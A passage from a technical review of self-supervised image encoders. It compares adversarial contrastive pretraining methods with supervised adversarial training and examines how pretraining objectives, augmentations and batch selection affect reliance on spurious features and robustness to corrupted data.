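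| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| SimCLR, no attacks | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| Both views attacked | 78.7% | 50.1% |
| One view attacked, separate normalisation | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Dual stream, separate normalisation | 82.2% | 52.8% |
| Dual stream, shared normalisation | 73.2% | 40.1% |

Ordinary SimCLR pretraining raised clean accuracy but raised accuracy under attack by less than a point, as expected if resistance has to be trained in. Attacking both augmented views without including a clean pair lowered clean accuracy below that of a network with no pretraining, probably because the task had become too hard for the encoder to learn good features.

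Using the same normalisation settings for clean and attacked images lowered accuracy under attack by 12.7 points. Jiang and colleagues also froze one ACL encoder and trained a linear classifier on adversarial examples. Accuracy under PGD was 44.2% with the settings for attacked images, but 0.3% with the settings for clean images and all other weights unchanged. A developer who loaded the wrong settings would lose nearly all the protection and wouldn't notice from clean accuracy, which was higher with the clean settings.

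ACL pretraining improved robustness less on a larger network. On WideResNet-34-10, a standard architecture in this field, it raised accuracy under PGD attack from 55.5% to 56.7%.

### AdvCL: high-frequency views and pseudo-labels

ACL still needed adversarial fine-tuning for its best results. Fan and colleagues wanted an encoder that stays robust when the user only adds an ordinary linear probe, which takes much less compute. Their method, AdvCL, changes both the views and the loss.

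RoCL and ACL attack crops with distorted colours, but a real attacker usually attacks the whole image. AdvCL therefore attacks the original photograph and matches the result with two ordinary augmented views. It also adds a fourth view containing only the image's high frequencies (edges and fine texture), isolated with a Fourier transform. Fan and colleagues chose this view because high frequencies help ordinary accuracy and attackers tend to concentrate their changes there.

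The other addition supplies something like classes. A separately pretrained network computes features for every image, and a program groups them into clusters. Each image's cluster number *c* becomes a pseudo-label, a label that no person assigned. With *τ*₁(*x*) and *τ*₂(*x*) for the augmented views, *x_h* for the high-frequency view and *ℓ*_CE for the cross-entropy loss, AdvCL minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\left(\tau_1(x),\tau_2(x),x+\delta,x_h\right)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta',c)$$

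The second term is supervised adversarial training with cluster assignments in place of human labels. Fan and colleagues averaged this term over groupings into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters, so they didn't need to know the true number of classes.

The high-frequency view contributed little when the parts of the method were tested separately. With a linear probe, attacking both augmented views gave 42.5% accuracy under PGD. Attacking the original image instead gave 50.2%, and adding the high-frequency view raised this to 50.5%. Removing the pseudo-labels from the full method lowered accuracy to 48.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from attacking the original image, which is the kind of input the encoder receives in use.

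Under AutoAttack, AdvCL reached 42.57%, slightly above the 42.22% for supervised adversarial training in the same test. But the network that produced the pseudo-labels had been pretrained on ImageNet, so AdvCL had access to extra images. When Luo and colleagues replaced that network with one pretrained on CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy fell to 37.46%. The cause of this fall is unclear, because in Fan and colleagues' own comparison, with ten clusters and PGD, pseudo-labels based on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet gave almost identical results.

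Fan and colleagues also moved encoders to STL-10, a different set of photographs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Pretraining method | CIFAR-10 to STL-10, linear probe | CIFAR-10 to STL-10, adversarial fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 to STL-10, linear probe | CIFAR-100 to STL-10, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 22.3% | 33.1% | 19.5% | 29.2% |
| RoCL | 18.7% | 29.4% | 12.4% | 27.6% |
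| ACL | 25.3% | 32.5% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| AdvCL | 25.7% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.5% |

With a linear probe, ACL and AdvCL both transferred better than the supervised encoder. When transferred from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, AdvCL also classified 63.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 54.7% for the supervised encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced AdvCL's lead under attack from 3.5 percentage points to 1.6. AdvCL's pseudo-labels drew on ImageNet, so its advantage on new photographs may partly come from that dataset's wider range of images.

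### DynACL: strong augmentation first, weak augmentation later

By 2023, label-free methods trained only on CIFAR-10 still trailed basic supervised adversarial training by more than eight points under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues attributed this gap to the strong augmentations that contrastive learning needs to bring photographs of the same class together. They found that these augmentations also harm robustness.

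One reason is the gap between training and test images, which is about six times as large as in supervised adversarial training. This figure is based on maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that grows as two sets of images diverge. An encoder can therefore learn to resist attacks on small, discoloured crops without learning to resist them on whole photographs.

They supported this with a theorem. If the augmented images lie within a distance *ρ* of the test images, then with high probability

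$$\text{test loss}\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\text{robust training loss}+\text{sampling error}$$

where *γ* also sets how strongly the robust loss penalises large changes. A greater distance weakens the guarantee. It doesn't prove that the test loss actually rises, since the true loss may lie far below the bound, so the case rests mainly on the experiments.

Strong augmentations can also make classes impossible to separate under attack. If two images from different classes differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can turn both into the same image halfway between them, and no classifier can label that image correctly for both. Under mild augmentations, every pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by more than 16/255 at some pixel, but the smallest distance drops close to zero under the augmentations usually used in contrastive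 learning.

Luo and colleagues controlled the strength of augmentation with a parameter *s*, which ranges from 0 to 1. At *s* = 1, a crop can cover as little as 10% of the image and the colour changes are at full strength. At *s* = 0, the only augmentation is a horizontal flip. Weaker augmentation improved ACL's robustness but lowered its clean accuracy. The best compromise, around *s* = 0.5, gave 41.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below the 46.23% for supervised adversarial training.

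Their method, DynACL, instead changes the strength during training:

$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T}$$

Here *t* counts passes over the data, *T* = 1,000 is the total, *K* = 50 is the length of each stage, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The strength starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 every 50 passes. Halfway through training, it is 0.5 and a crop covers at least 55% of the image. In the last 50 passes, it is 0.05 and a crop covers at least 95.5%. The encoder learns to group related photographs early in training and ends by training on images much like those in the test set.

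DynACL also shifts weight from ACL's clean loss to its adversarial loss as the augmentation weakens:

$$L(t)=(1-w(t))\,\ell_{\text{clean}}+(1+w(t))\,\ell_{\text{adv}},\qquad w(t)=\tfrac{2}{3}(1-s(t))$$

Both losses start with a weight of 1. Halfway through, the weights are 0.67 and 1.33, and at the end they are about 0.37 and 1.63. Keeping the weights equal throughout made the finished method about 1.7 points less robust.

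A problem remains after this pretraining, because the encoder has learned to tell photographs apart but a classifier has to tell classes apart. DynACL++ adds a short final stage. It clusters the images using the encoder's features with the clean normalisation settings, which are more accurate on ordinary images, and uses the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. It then fits a linear classifier for 10 passes while the encoder stays frozen, and adversarially trains the whole network for another 25. No human labels enter until the final linear probe. On CIFAR-10, the two additions to ACL had these effects:

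| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% |
| ACL with pseudo-label stage | 77.40% | 43.24% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% |
| DynACL++ (both) | 79.81% | 46.46% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.23% |

DynACL also uses BYOL's slowly averaged teacher and blocked gradient, but these don't explain the improvement. Without them it scored 44.92% under attack, almost the same as with them, though clean accuracy was lower. The improvement didn't require more computing time either. DynACL++ took 30.3 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 105 for AdvCL.

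Luo and colleagues describe DynACL++ as the first self-supervised method to beat its supervised counterpart. Its lead under attack was only 0.23 points, and it was 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack was 20.05%, compared with 23.27% for supervised training. On STL-10, it was ahead, with 47.21% compared with 29.21%, probably because that dataset has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which only the label-free methods could use.

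DynACL seems to avoid the overfitting that often occurs in supervised adversarial training, where the network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. In Luo and colleagues' runs, supervised training began to overfit after about 100 passes, while DynACL's robustness on test images was still rising after 2,000.

### Where label-free training stands now

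The supervised figure of about 46% comes from the basic 2017 method, and supervised training has improved a great deal since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks this progress using AutoAttack, a set of attacks, some with full access to the network and some without. RobustBench standardised the test because many published defences had looked stronger than they were, and it also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

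*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reviewed 98 models listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. That is almost 29 points above DynACL++ under attack and 14 points above it on clean images. Even this network gives up some clean accuracy for its robustness, since the best ordinary classifier in the comparison reached 99.5% on clean images.

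The leading model combines adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024), a step that developers apply afterwards. In each channel of the network, *MeanSparse* replaces values close to the channel's average over the training set with that average, so an attacker can no longer use small variations around it. This supports the view that robustness has to be built in deliberately, but not that labels are dispensable.

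Network size explains some of the 29-point gap, because the leading model is a WideResNet-94-16, which is larger than the ResNet-18 that DynACL++ used. A supervised PreActResNet-18 is a fairer comparison because it is a similar network to DynACL++'s. According to *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces the leaderboard, that model reached 58.50% under attack and 87.35% on clean images. It had trained on an additional 100 million synthetic images. The gap at similar size is therefore about 12 points, and it already existed when DynACL appeared, since the supervised result dates from 2021.

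Label-free training caught up with the basic supervised method on CIFAR-10 but not with the best supervised models. The average leaderboard model in Bunzel's review also scored well above DynACL++, at 53.4% under attack.

More recent work on contrastive defences doesn't clearly narrow the gap. In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) train an encoder to match clean images with two attacked versions of them, then fit a linear classifier on the frozen features. They didn't test it with AutoAttack. Their ResNet-50 scored 68.7% under PGD, close to the best supervised results, but only 55.3% under FGSM at the same bound. FGSM should normally be the weaker attack, so the PGD test probably missed many successful changes. The network's accuracy is at most 55.3% against an attacker who can choose FGSM. Their ResNet-18, the size that DynACL++ used, scored 31.3% under PGD and 25.8% under FGSM.

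Other researchers protect existing encoders instead of training robust ones from scratch. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) adversarially tunes a pretrained encoder for 20 passes and tests it on several downstream datasets. It focuses on attackers with limited knowledge of the system, so its scores can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's. DeACL, an earlier method, also starts from an ordinary pretrained encoder and trains a robust network to reproduce its features.

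### Whether pretraining still helps when supervised training has more data

Critics can object that these gains come from comparing label-free pretraining with a weak form of supervised training. A developer with all the CIFAR-10 labels can generate more images and train on those. The PreActResNet-18, which was trained this way, was about 12 points more robust than the basic supervised network in Luo and colleagues' study, although the two networks differed in other ways too.

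Pretraining gives much smaller gains when all the labels are available. In Luo and colleagues' tests, adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights gave 50.54% accuracy under AutoAttack after DynACL pretraining, compared with 48.96% for supervised adversarial training. The extra pseudo-label stage no longer helped (50.31%). ACL's gain was also smaller on the larger WideResNet, and Kucer and colleagues found none with their best version of adversarial training.

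None of these experiments gave the same generated images to both approaches. Kim and colleagues point out that label-free adversarial training can use any amount of unlabelled data, so it might also improve with 100 million extra images. A fair test would train one architecture on the same enlarged dataset, with and without label-free adversarial pretraining, and measure the robustness of both models with AutoAttack. Until someone does this, the evidence favours the objection for developers who have plenty of labels.

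The case for pretraining is much stronger when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues started with a semi-supervised method called UAT++, which uses a classifier trained on the few labelled images to guess labels for the rest, and then trains adversarially on everything. They compared it with a version that began with ACL pretraining:

| CIFAR-10 labels available | Accuracy under PGD, UAT++ | Accuracy under PGD, with ACL | Clean accuracy, UAT++ | Clean accuracy, with ACL |
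|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.4% | 51.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| 1% | 30.5% | 50.7% | 41.9% | 75.7% |

ACL pretraining raised accuracy under attack by 20 points when 1% of the labels, about 500 images, were available. With 10% of the labels, it raised accuracy under attack by less than one point and clean accuracy by almost six. DynACL++ later reached 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1% of the labels, slightly more than basic supervised adversarial training reached with all of them.

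Jiang and colleagues traced the difference to the guessed labels. With 1% of the true labels, the classifier built on ACL's features labeled 86.7% of the training images correctly, compared with 37.7% for the one without pretraining. Generated images wouldn't solve this problem, because supervised adversarial training needs labels for them too. A developer with only a few hundred labels could use label-free pretraining to build a classifier that supplies the missing labels, then train adversarially on the real and generated images together.

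## Can pretraining cure reliance on spurious features?

A better pretrained encoder usually won't stop a classifier from relying on backgrounds, according to Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They distinguish two reasons why a model fails on shifted data. The model may have to extrapolate, for example from daytime photographs to night-time ones, or its training data may be biased, as when 90% of the cats appear indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. As a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

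They call a shift "out-of-support" if it includes inputs that the training distribution could not reasonably have produced, and "in-support" otherwise. Reversing the link between animals and settings is an in-support shift, because the training data already contain a few outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

### Why the starting weights matter only outside the training data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, where a linear classifier with weights *w* learns to separate two classes. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a subspace *W* of the possible inputs, because some features never vary in the training data. Gradient descent that starts from weights *w*_init then ends at

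$$\hat{w}=w^{*}+\operatorname{proj}_{W^{\perp}}w_{\text{init}}$$

The term *w*\* lies in *W* and depends only on the training data. Training never changes the other term, which is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to *W*.

For example, suppose one feature measures how much a photograph looks like an outdoor scene, another measures how dark it is, and darkness is zero in every training photograph. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weight on darkness keeps its starting value. A random start may give darkness a large weight, which would disrupt predictions at night, while a pretrained start may give it a weight near zero. But the weight on outdoor scenery ends up at the value that best fits the biased data, wherever it started.

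The theorem assumes fixed features, training until convergence, and data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. Fine-tuning changes the features and often stops early, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens in a deep network.

### Testing the rule on images

To test the rule on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. For one in-support shift, they tinted half the training images with a colour specific to their class and the rest with random colours, then gave every test image a random tint. For the other, they made some classes rarer than others in training and reversed the frequencies at test time. For the two out-of-support shifts, they changed only the test images, tinting them in one case and turning them upside down in the other.

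Compared with a transformer trained from scratch, two fine-tuned pretrained transformers had close to zero effective robustness on both in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support ones. However, pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, perhaps because examples without that tint were so rare that using them resembled extrapolation.

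This exception helps reconcile the rule with the MNIST-CIFAR experiment by Shi, Torr and colleagues, where self-supervised encoders did better than a supervised one once the head was retrained. Their training data never paired a 0 with a plane, so the shift was out-of-support by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition.

Results on natural shifts were similar. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from images in ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, then used it to find the shifted images that looked as if they could have come from ImageNet. Across 55 pretrained models, effective robustness was much lower on these images than on the rest. The groups were very uneven, since only 162 sketches resembled ImageNet images and more than 50,000 did not, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard the images were.

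The controlled tests used CLIP, which learned from captions, and AugReg, which learned from labels. Neither is a self-supervised image encoder. The theorem does not depend on how pretraining produced the starting weights, but an experiment with encoders such as DINO or MAE would be more direct evidence.

### A small de-biased dataset against a large biased one

If pretraining supplies the ability to extrapolate, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They used an image editor to make a second version of each of a set of photographs of women, with the opposite hair colour, and kept only the changes inside the hair region. Age, face shape and background then couldn't predict hair colour, even if nobody had listed them as possible biases.

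Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave high overall accuracy, and worst-group accuracy much higher than the overall accuracy would predict. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave almost no such benefit. Although the 64 images included no men, the model fine-tuned on them classified men's hair better than models trained from scratch on edited images did. The models trained from scratch also became less biased but were much less accurate, even with many more examples.

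Pretraining and de-biasing can therefore complement each other. On the FMoW satellite images, a model has to handle images from later years and perform well in regions with few training images. Pretraining improved effective robustness, as did retraining the head on region-balanced data, and combining the two improved it most. The two methods mostly corrected different images, as would be expected if they address different failures.

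Pretraining can also add biases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

### Shortcuts in contrastive training

The most harmful shortcut in contrastive training is a feature that both views of an image share and no other image has, such as a unique watermark.

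Suppose a network recognises only the watermark, so that the positive's similarity to the anchor is 1 and that of all 510 negatives in a batch is 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the positive's probability is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+510}=97.7\%$$

The loss is then 0.02, compared with 6.24 for guessing. The negatives' combined probability is only 2.3%, so training does little to make the network learn what the photograph shows. A feature that many images share, such as the lighting of one microscope, is less damaging because the network still has to tell that microscope's images apart.

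Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, tested this directly. They covered a ninth of each image, in the top-left corner, with a random patch, pretrained encoders on the marked images, and fitted linear probes:

| Method | STL-10, clean | STL-10, watermarked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 55.5% | 56.1% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
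| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8% | 52.2% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

SimCLR's accuracy fell exactly to chance on both datasets. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed images from its features, they recovered the watermark and little else. MAE was almost unaffected, probably because a random patch in the corner doesn't help a network fill in the rest of the picture. The weakness therefore comes from the matching task rather than from self-supervision in general.

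Wang and colleagues' own method also uses two views, but it trains the encoder to keep everything in one view that helps predict the other. To check this, it compares the distribution of the first view given the whole second view with its distribution given only the second view's features. If *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the two distributions being compared, the check is whether

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X'-X\ \middle|\ \tfrac{1}{2}(X+X')=z\right]=0\quad\text{for every } z$$

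When the distributions are identical, swapping *X* and *X*′ reverses the difference without moving the midpoint, so the average difference is zero. The converse has also been proved. Training penalises any departure from zero, so a model cannot reach a low loss just by recognising the watermark.

The zero-flow encoder still records the watermark, along with other content. Its accuracy is also low, partly because Wang and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional layers. The experiment is good evidence about how SimCLR fails, but it doesn't yet justify replacing SimCLR.

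### Feature suppression

Some features of ordinary photographs are easier to learn than others. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) say that an encoder suppresses a feature if the feature's value doesn't affect the distribution of the encoder's outputs. They proved that, for any given feature, some encoders that minimize the InfoNCE loss suppress it and others preserve it, assuming unlimited negatives and features spread evenly over a sphere.

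The reason follows from alignment and uniformity. If colour varied evenly over a sphere, an encoder that encoded only colour would give both views of an image the same vector and spread different images evenly. It would achieve perfect alignment and uniformity without representing anything about shape.

Robinson and colleagues looked for this effect in generated images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss were better at predicting colour but worse at predicting shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, those with a lower loss were also better at recognising the digits but worse at recognising the objects behind them.

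Making the matching task harder, with a lower temperature or more similar negatives, led the encoder to represent shape and texture better but colour less well. They explain this trade-off by showing that when the anchor, the positive and the negatives all share a feature, the optimal encoder suppresses it because it can't help to pick out the positive.

Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the features the network currently relies on less useful without changing the images. It lowers the positive's similarity by *ε* and raises every negative's by the same amount:

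$$\ell_{\varepsilon}=-\log\frac{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{(s^{-}_k+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

In the earlier invented example at *τ* = 0.5, setting *ε* to 0.1 gives the positive and negative A the same value, 0.7, and raises the loss from 0.71 to 0.93. Training minimises the average of this modified loss and the ordinary one, so the network can keep its old features while it learns new ones.

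On the generated images, this improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real photographs were small, with MoCo v2 rising from 80.4% to 81.1% on 100 ImageNet classes. These tests used ordinary data, so they show that the encoder kept more features, but not that a classifier built on it would stop using a spurious one.

### Camera and compression traces

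Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Compression, resizing and the camera leave faint traces in an image's pixels, and these traces can correlate with what the image shows. In a large web collection, photographs captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether encoders exploit such correlations.

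One of their tests classifies each test image by its nearest training images in feature space. In one version, training images of the correct class have the same JPEG compression settings as the test image, and all others have different settings. The other version reverses this. An encoder whose features didn't depend on compression would be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression affects the classification.

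Stojnić and colleagues then recompressed ImageNet so that JPEG settings predicted the class to varying degrees, and trained supervised ResNet-50s on the results. Stronger correlations made the networks more sensitive to compression, and strong ones also made them less accurate on ordinary images. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, so they had learned to use low-level traces in general. Models trained on captions also became more easily distracted when camera settings correlated more strongly with topics.

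The existing self-supervised encoders DINO and DINOv2 were less sensitive than models trained with captions or labels, but they were still affected, probably because both views of a photograph carry the same traces, which help the network match them. Stojnić and colleagues didn't vary the correlations for a self-supervised encoder, so their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence about labels and captions.

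Augmentation may explain much of DINOv2's advantage. Adding DINOv2's colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion to supervised training made the ResNet-50 far less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. It also raised the model's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Developers can therefore get some of the same protection while training with labels.

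Reliance on spurious features can also be reduced after pretraining. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer and trained it to keep a classifier from recovering an image's JPEG settings. The layer made all three families of encoder less sensitive to traces of compression and to other traces. On shifted ImageNet tests, it helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

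### Rebalancing the pretraining data

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Views Can Be Deceiving* that rebalancing a biased pretraining set doesn't reliably prevent reliance on spurious features, and they blame the augmentations. Cropping and recolouring a photograph of a water bird may make the bird look like a land bird, but are less likely to make the water look like land. Contrastive training would then bring images with the same background closer together than images with the same kind of bird.

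To check this, they trained classifiers to separate pairs of groups and measured how often the classifiers mistook augmented images of one group for the other. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for different kinds of bird on the same background and 11.2% for the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. The order was the same on the three other datasets they measured. Equalising the sizes of the groups doesn't change which images the augmentations make alike.

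Their alternative, LateTVG, changes the features instead of the data. It passes one view through the ordinary encoder and the other through a pruned copy, in which the smallest weights in the last layers are set to zero, and trains the two outputs to match. The idea is that pruning damages the features of unusual examples most, so the matching loss gives those examples more weight. The method needs no group information during pretraining.

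The table gives accuracy on the worst group for SimSiam encoders, each with a linear probe trained on group-balanced data. Downsampling discards images from the larger groups, and upsampling repeats images from the smaller ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining | Downsampling | Upsampling | LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MetaShift (objects in varied contexts) | 42.3% | 46.2% | 45.0% | 79.6% |
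| CIFAR-10 with a spurious feature | 43.4% | 29.0% | 24.0% | 61.4% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 56.3% |

Resampling helped a little on some datasets but seriously hurt performance on one. With its best settings, LateTVG helped on all four, but its very large gain on MetaShift shrank to 14 points when Hamidieh and colleagues used SimCLR instead of SimSiam. Guessing would score 50% on Waterbirds, so a linear probe could extract little information about the birds even from the improved encoder. Supervised training was still better on every dataset except CelebA.

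These results are evidence against the view that training without labels preserves the features a shortcut would otherwise crowd out. The self-supervised features failed on the worst groups even when the probe had balanced data, which was enough to fix this problem in the supervised networks that Izmailov and colleagues tested. However, those networks had started from ImageNet weights, while these encoders saw only the small, biased datasets.

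### Choosing batches that share the spurious feature

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, rebalance each batch instead of the whole dataset. They treat the anchor as a label that the network must recover from the other view, and they model that view as generated from the anchor and an unobserved variable *s*, such as background or style. If *s* is statistically independent of the anchor within a batch, it no longer helps the network identify the anchor.

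Because *s* is unlabeled, they first fit a generative model that estimates it for each pair of views. They use the estimate to calculate a propensity score, the probability of each possible anchor given *s*. They then pick a pair at random and fill the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to its own. If the model works as intended, the images in a batch have similar backgrounds, so the network must tell them apart by something else. Robinson and colleagues' result about shared features is a reason to expect the encoder to suppress those backgrounds.

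| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 76.2% | 19.2% | 12.7% |
| SimCLR with matched batches | 78.0% | 24.9% | 23.5% |
| MAE | 74.9% | 17.6% | 15.1% |
| MAE with matched batches | 77.2% | 22.1% | 24.9% |

In the coloured-digit test, the link between colour and digit reverses after training. Matched batches improved every score, but the classifiers still misclassified at least three-quarters of the worst group, so they still relied heavily on the background. MAE did no better than SimCLR here, even though watermarks barely affected it. A background that predicts the label can mislead the downstream classifier even if it was never a shortcut in pretraining.

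The method also depends on estimating the right variable. Qiang and colleagues assume a particular family of distributions for *s* and acknowledge that they haven't proved that their model identifies the spurious feature directly. If the model captured the bird's shape instead, matching would suppress the feature needed for the task.

### What would show that an objective removes shortcuts

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of the pretraining objective from that of the data used to train the classifier. Ordinary SimCLR scored 43.8% on the worst Waterbirds group in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests and 19.2% in Qiang and colleagues', a gap larger than the gain from either remedy. The studies differ in several ways, but much of the gap may arise because Hamidieh and colleagues trained the classifier on balanced data.

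A convincing experiment would pretrain the same architecture on the same biased images twice, once with an ordinary objective and once with the proposed one. Researchers would then fit two classifiers on each encoder, one using labelled data with the original bias and one using balanced data. They could not use group information to choose the settings, because that would bring de-biased data back in. If the new objective helped only the classifier fitted on balanced data, it would have preserved the right feature, but the balanced data would have removed the reliance on the wrong one. The experiment would show that the objective itself removes the shortcut only if the classifier fitted on biased data came close to the worst-group accuracy achieved with balanced data.

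Curing reliance on spurious features would also require some counterexamples in the training data. If every cow stands on grass, the labels fit "cow" and "grass" equally well, and there is no way to tell from them which one the developer meant, whatever the training objective. An encoder that always discarded backgrounds would avoid this problem but fail at tasks that need the background, such as classifying land use.

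Hamidieh and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this one. They varied the share of minority groups in the probe's training data on MetaShift, and LateTVG beat ordinary pretraining at every level of imbalance except the most extreme.

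## Does it matter whether the flaw lies in the training data or in the test data?

Where a flaw lies can determine whether self-supervised encoders are more robust to it than supervised ones. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* found that contrastive encoders lost a smaller share of their accuracy than supervised ones when the downstream data was distorted, but a larger share when the distortions were in the pretraining data.

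A likely reason is that self-supervised pretraining computes its training signal from the images, so damage to the images also damages the signal. Blurring an image doesn't make its label wrong, but labels can have other flaws, such as annotation errors or too few examples of some classes.

### Damaged pretraining images

The pretraining test again used gamma distortion and patch shuffling, but this time each ResNet-18 learned from a distorted copy of CIFAR-10. The supervised network trained for 30 passes and most of the contrastive networks for 200, which gave them similar accuracy on clean data.

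| Training method | Clean pretraining images | Gamma distortion | Shuffling, average of four kinds | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 89.5% | 87.4% | 71.3% | 16.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 88.7% | 85.8% | 67.0% | 20.3% |
| BYOL | 88.4% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 21.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 88.9% | 80.5% | 66.8% | 21.7% |
| DINO | 84.8% | 69.3% | 61.9% | 25.2% |

The gap was wider on 100 ImageNet classes. Over eight distortions, MoCo v2 lost 28% of its accuracy on average, while the supervised network lost about 11%. (The paper's text gives 6.65% for the supervised network, but that doesn't match the eight drops it lists.) The most damaging distortion reduced MoCo v2's accuracy from 74.4% to 30.9% and the supervised network's from 77.1% to 58.2%.

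The paper attributes the effect of shuffling patches to random cropping. Two crops of an ordinary photograph usually show related parts of one scene. After shuffling, a crop contains pieces from unrelated places, and crops no longer share a consistent layout. Supervised training depends less on cropping and can work without any augmentation.

To test this, the researchers cropped and recoloured each image first and shuffled it afterwards. MoCo v2's average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 77.6%, which reduced its relative drop from 23% to 6%. The supervised network lost 8% with the same order. Cropping therefore seems to account for most of the weakness to shuffling. It explains the weakness to gamma distortion less convincingly, because gamma distortion doesn't change the layout, and the researchers didn't test the new order on gamma distortion for MoCo v2. The new order isn't a practical remedy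 either, because a developer whose images arrive damaged can't crop them before the damage.

Replacing the photographs with generated ones had the opposite effect. Training on a synthetic copy of CIFAR-10 lowered supervised accuracy on real test images from 87.8% to 80.0%, but lowered MoCo v2's only from 82.6% to 82.2%. One possible reason is that some generated images don't show the requested class, which would give the supervised network wrong labels.

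### When more data doesn't remove the noise

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, proved that supervised and self-supervised linear models respond differently to noisy training inputs. In their setting, some components of each input are useful and the rest are noise. The augmentations add random variation, including a fresh sample of the noise multiplied by a number *α*. A higher *α* makes the augmentations imitate the noise more strongly.

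With unlimited data, a supervised model learns to ignore the noise whatever the value of *α*, because inputs with the same label contain many different noise values. A self-supervised model has no labels to help it do this. A model trained to match two views of an image can use the noise to match them if the augmentations don't change it enough, and a model trained to reconstruct the image has to reproduce the noise too. Both kinds of self-supervised model therefore need *α* to exceed a threshold, however much data they have.

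The thresholds are simplest with one useful component of variance *s* and one noise component of variance *g*. Suppose the other augmentations add variance *θ* to the useful component and nothing to the noise. The general formulas then reduce to

$$\alpha^2_{\text{matching}}=\frac{\theta}{s},\qquad \alpha^2_{\text{reconstruction}}=\frac{g}{s}\left(1+\frac{\theta}{s}\right)-1$$

If *s* and *θ* are both 1, matching views requires *α*² above 1 regardless of how strong the noise is. Reconstruction has no requirement when *g* is 0.25, because its threshold is negative, but it requires *α*² above 7 when *g* is 4. The thresholds are equal when *g* = *s*. In this simple case, reconstruction is safer when the noise is weaker than the useful signal, and matching views is safer when the noise is stronger.

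To test whether deep networks behave similarly, Van Assel and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet photographs with fixed corruptions. From the mildest to the most severe level, MAE, which reconstructs pixels, lost an average of 25.1% of its linear-probe accuracy, compared with 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO. This agrees with the theory for strong noise, although linear probes tend to understate the quality of MAE's features and BYOL used a different architecture.

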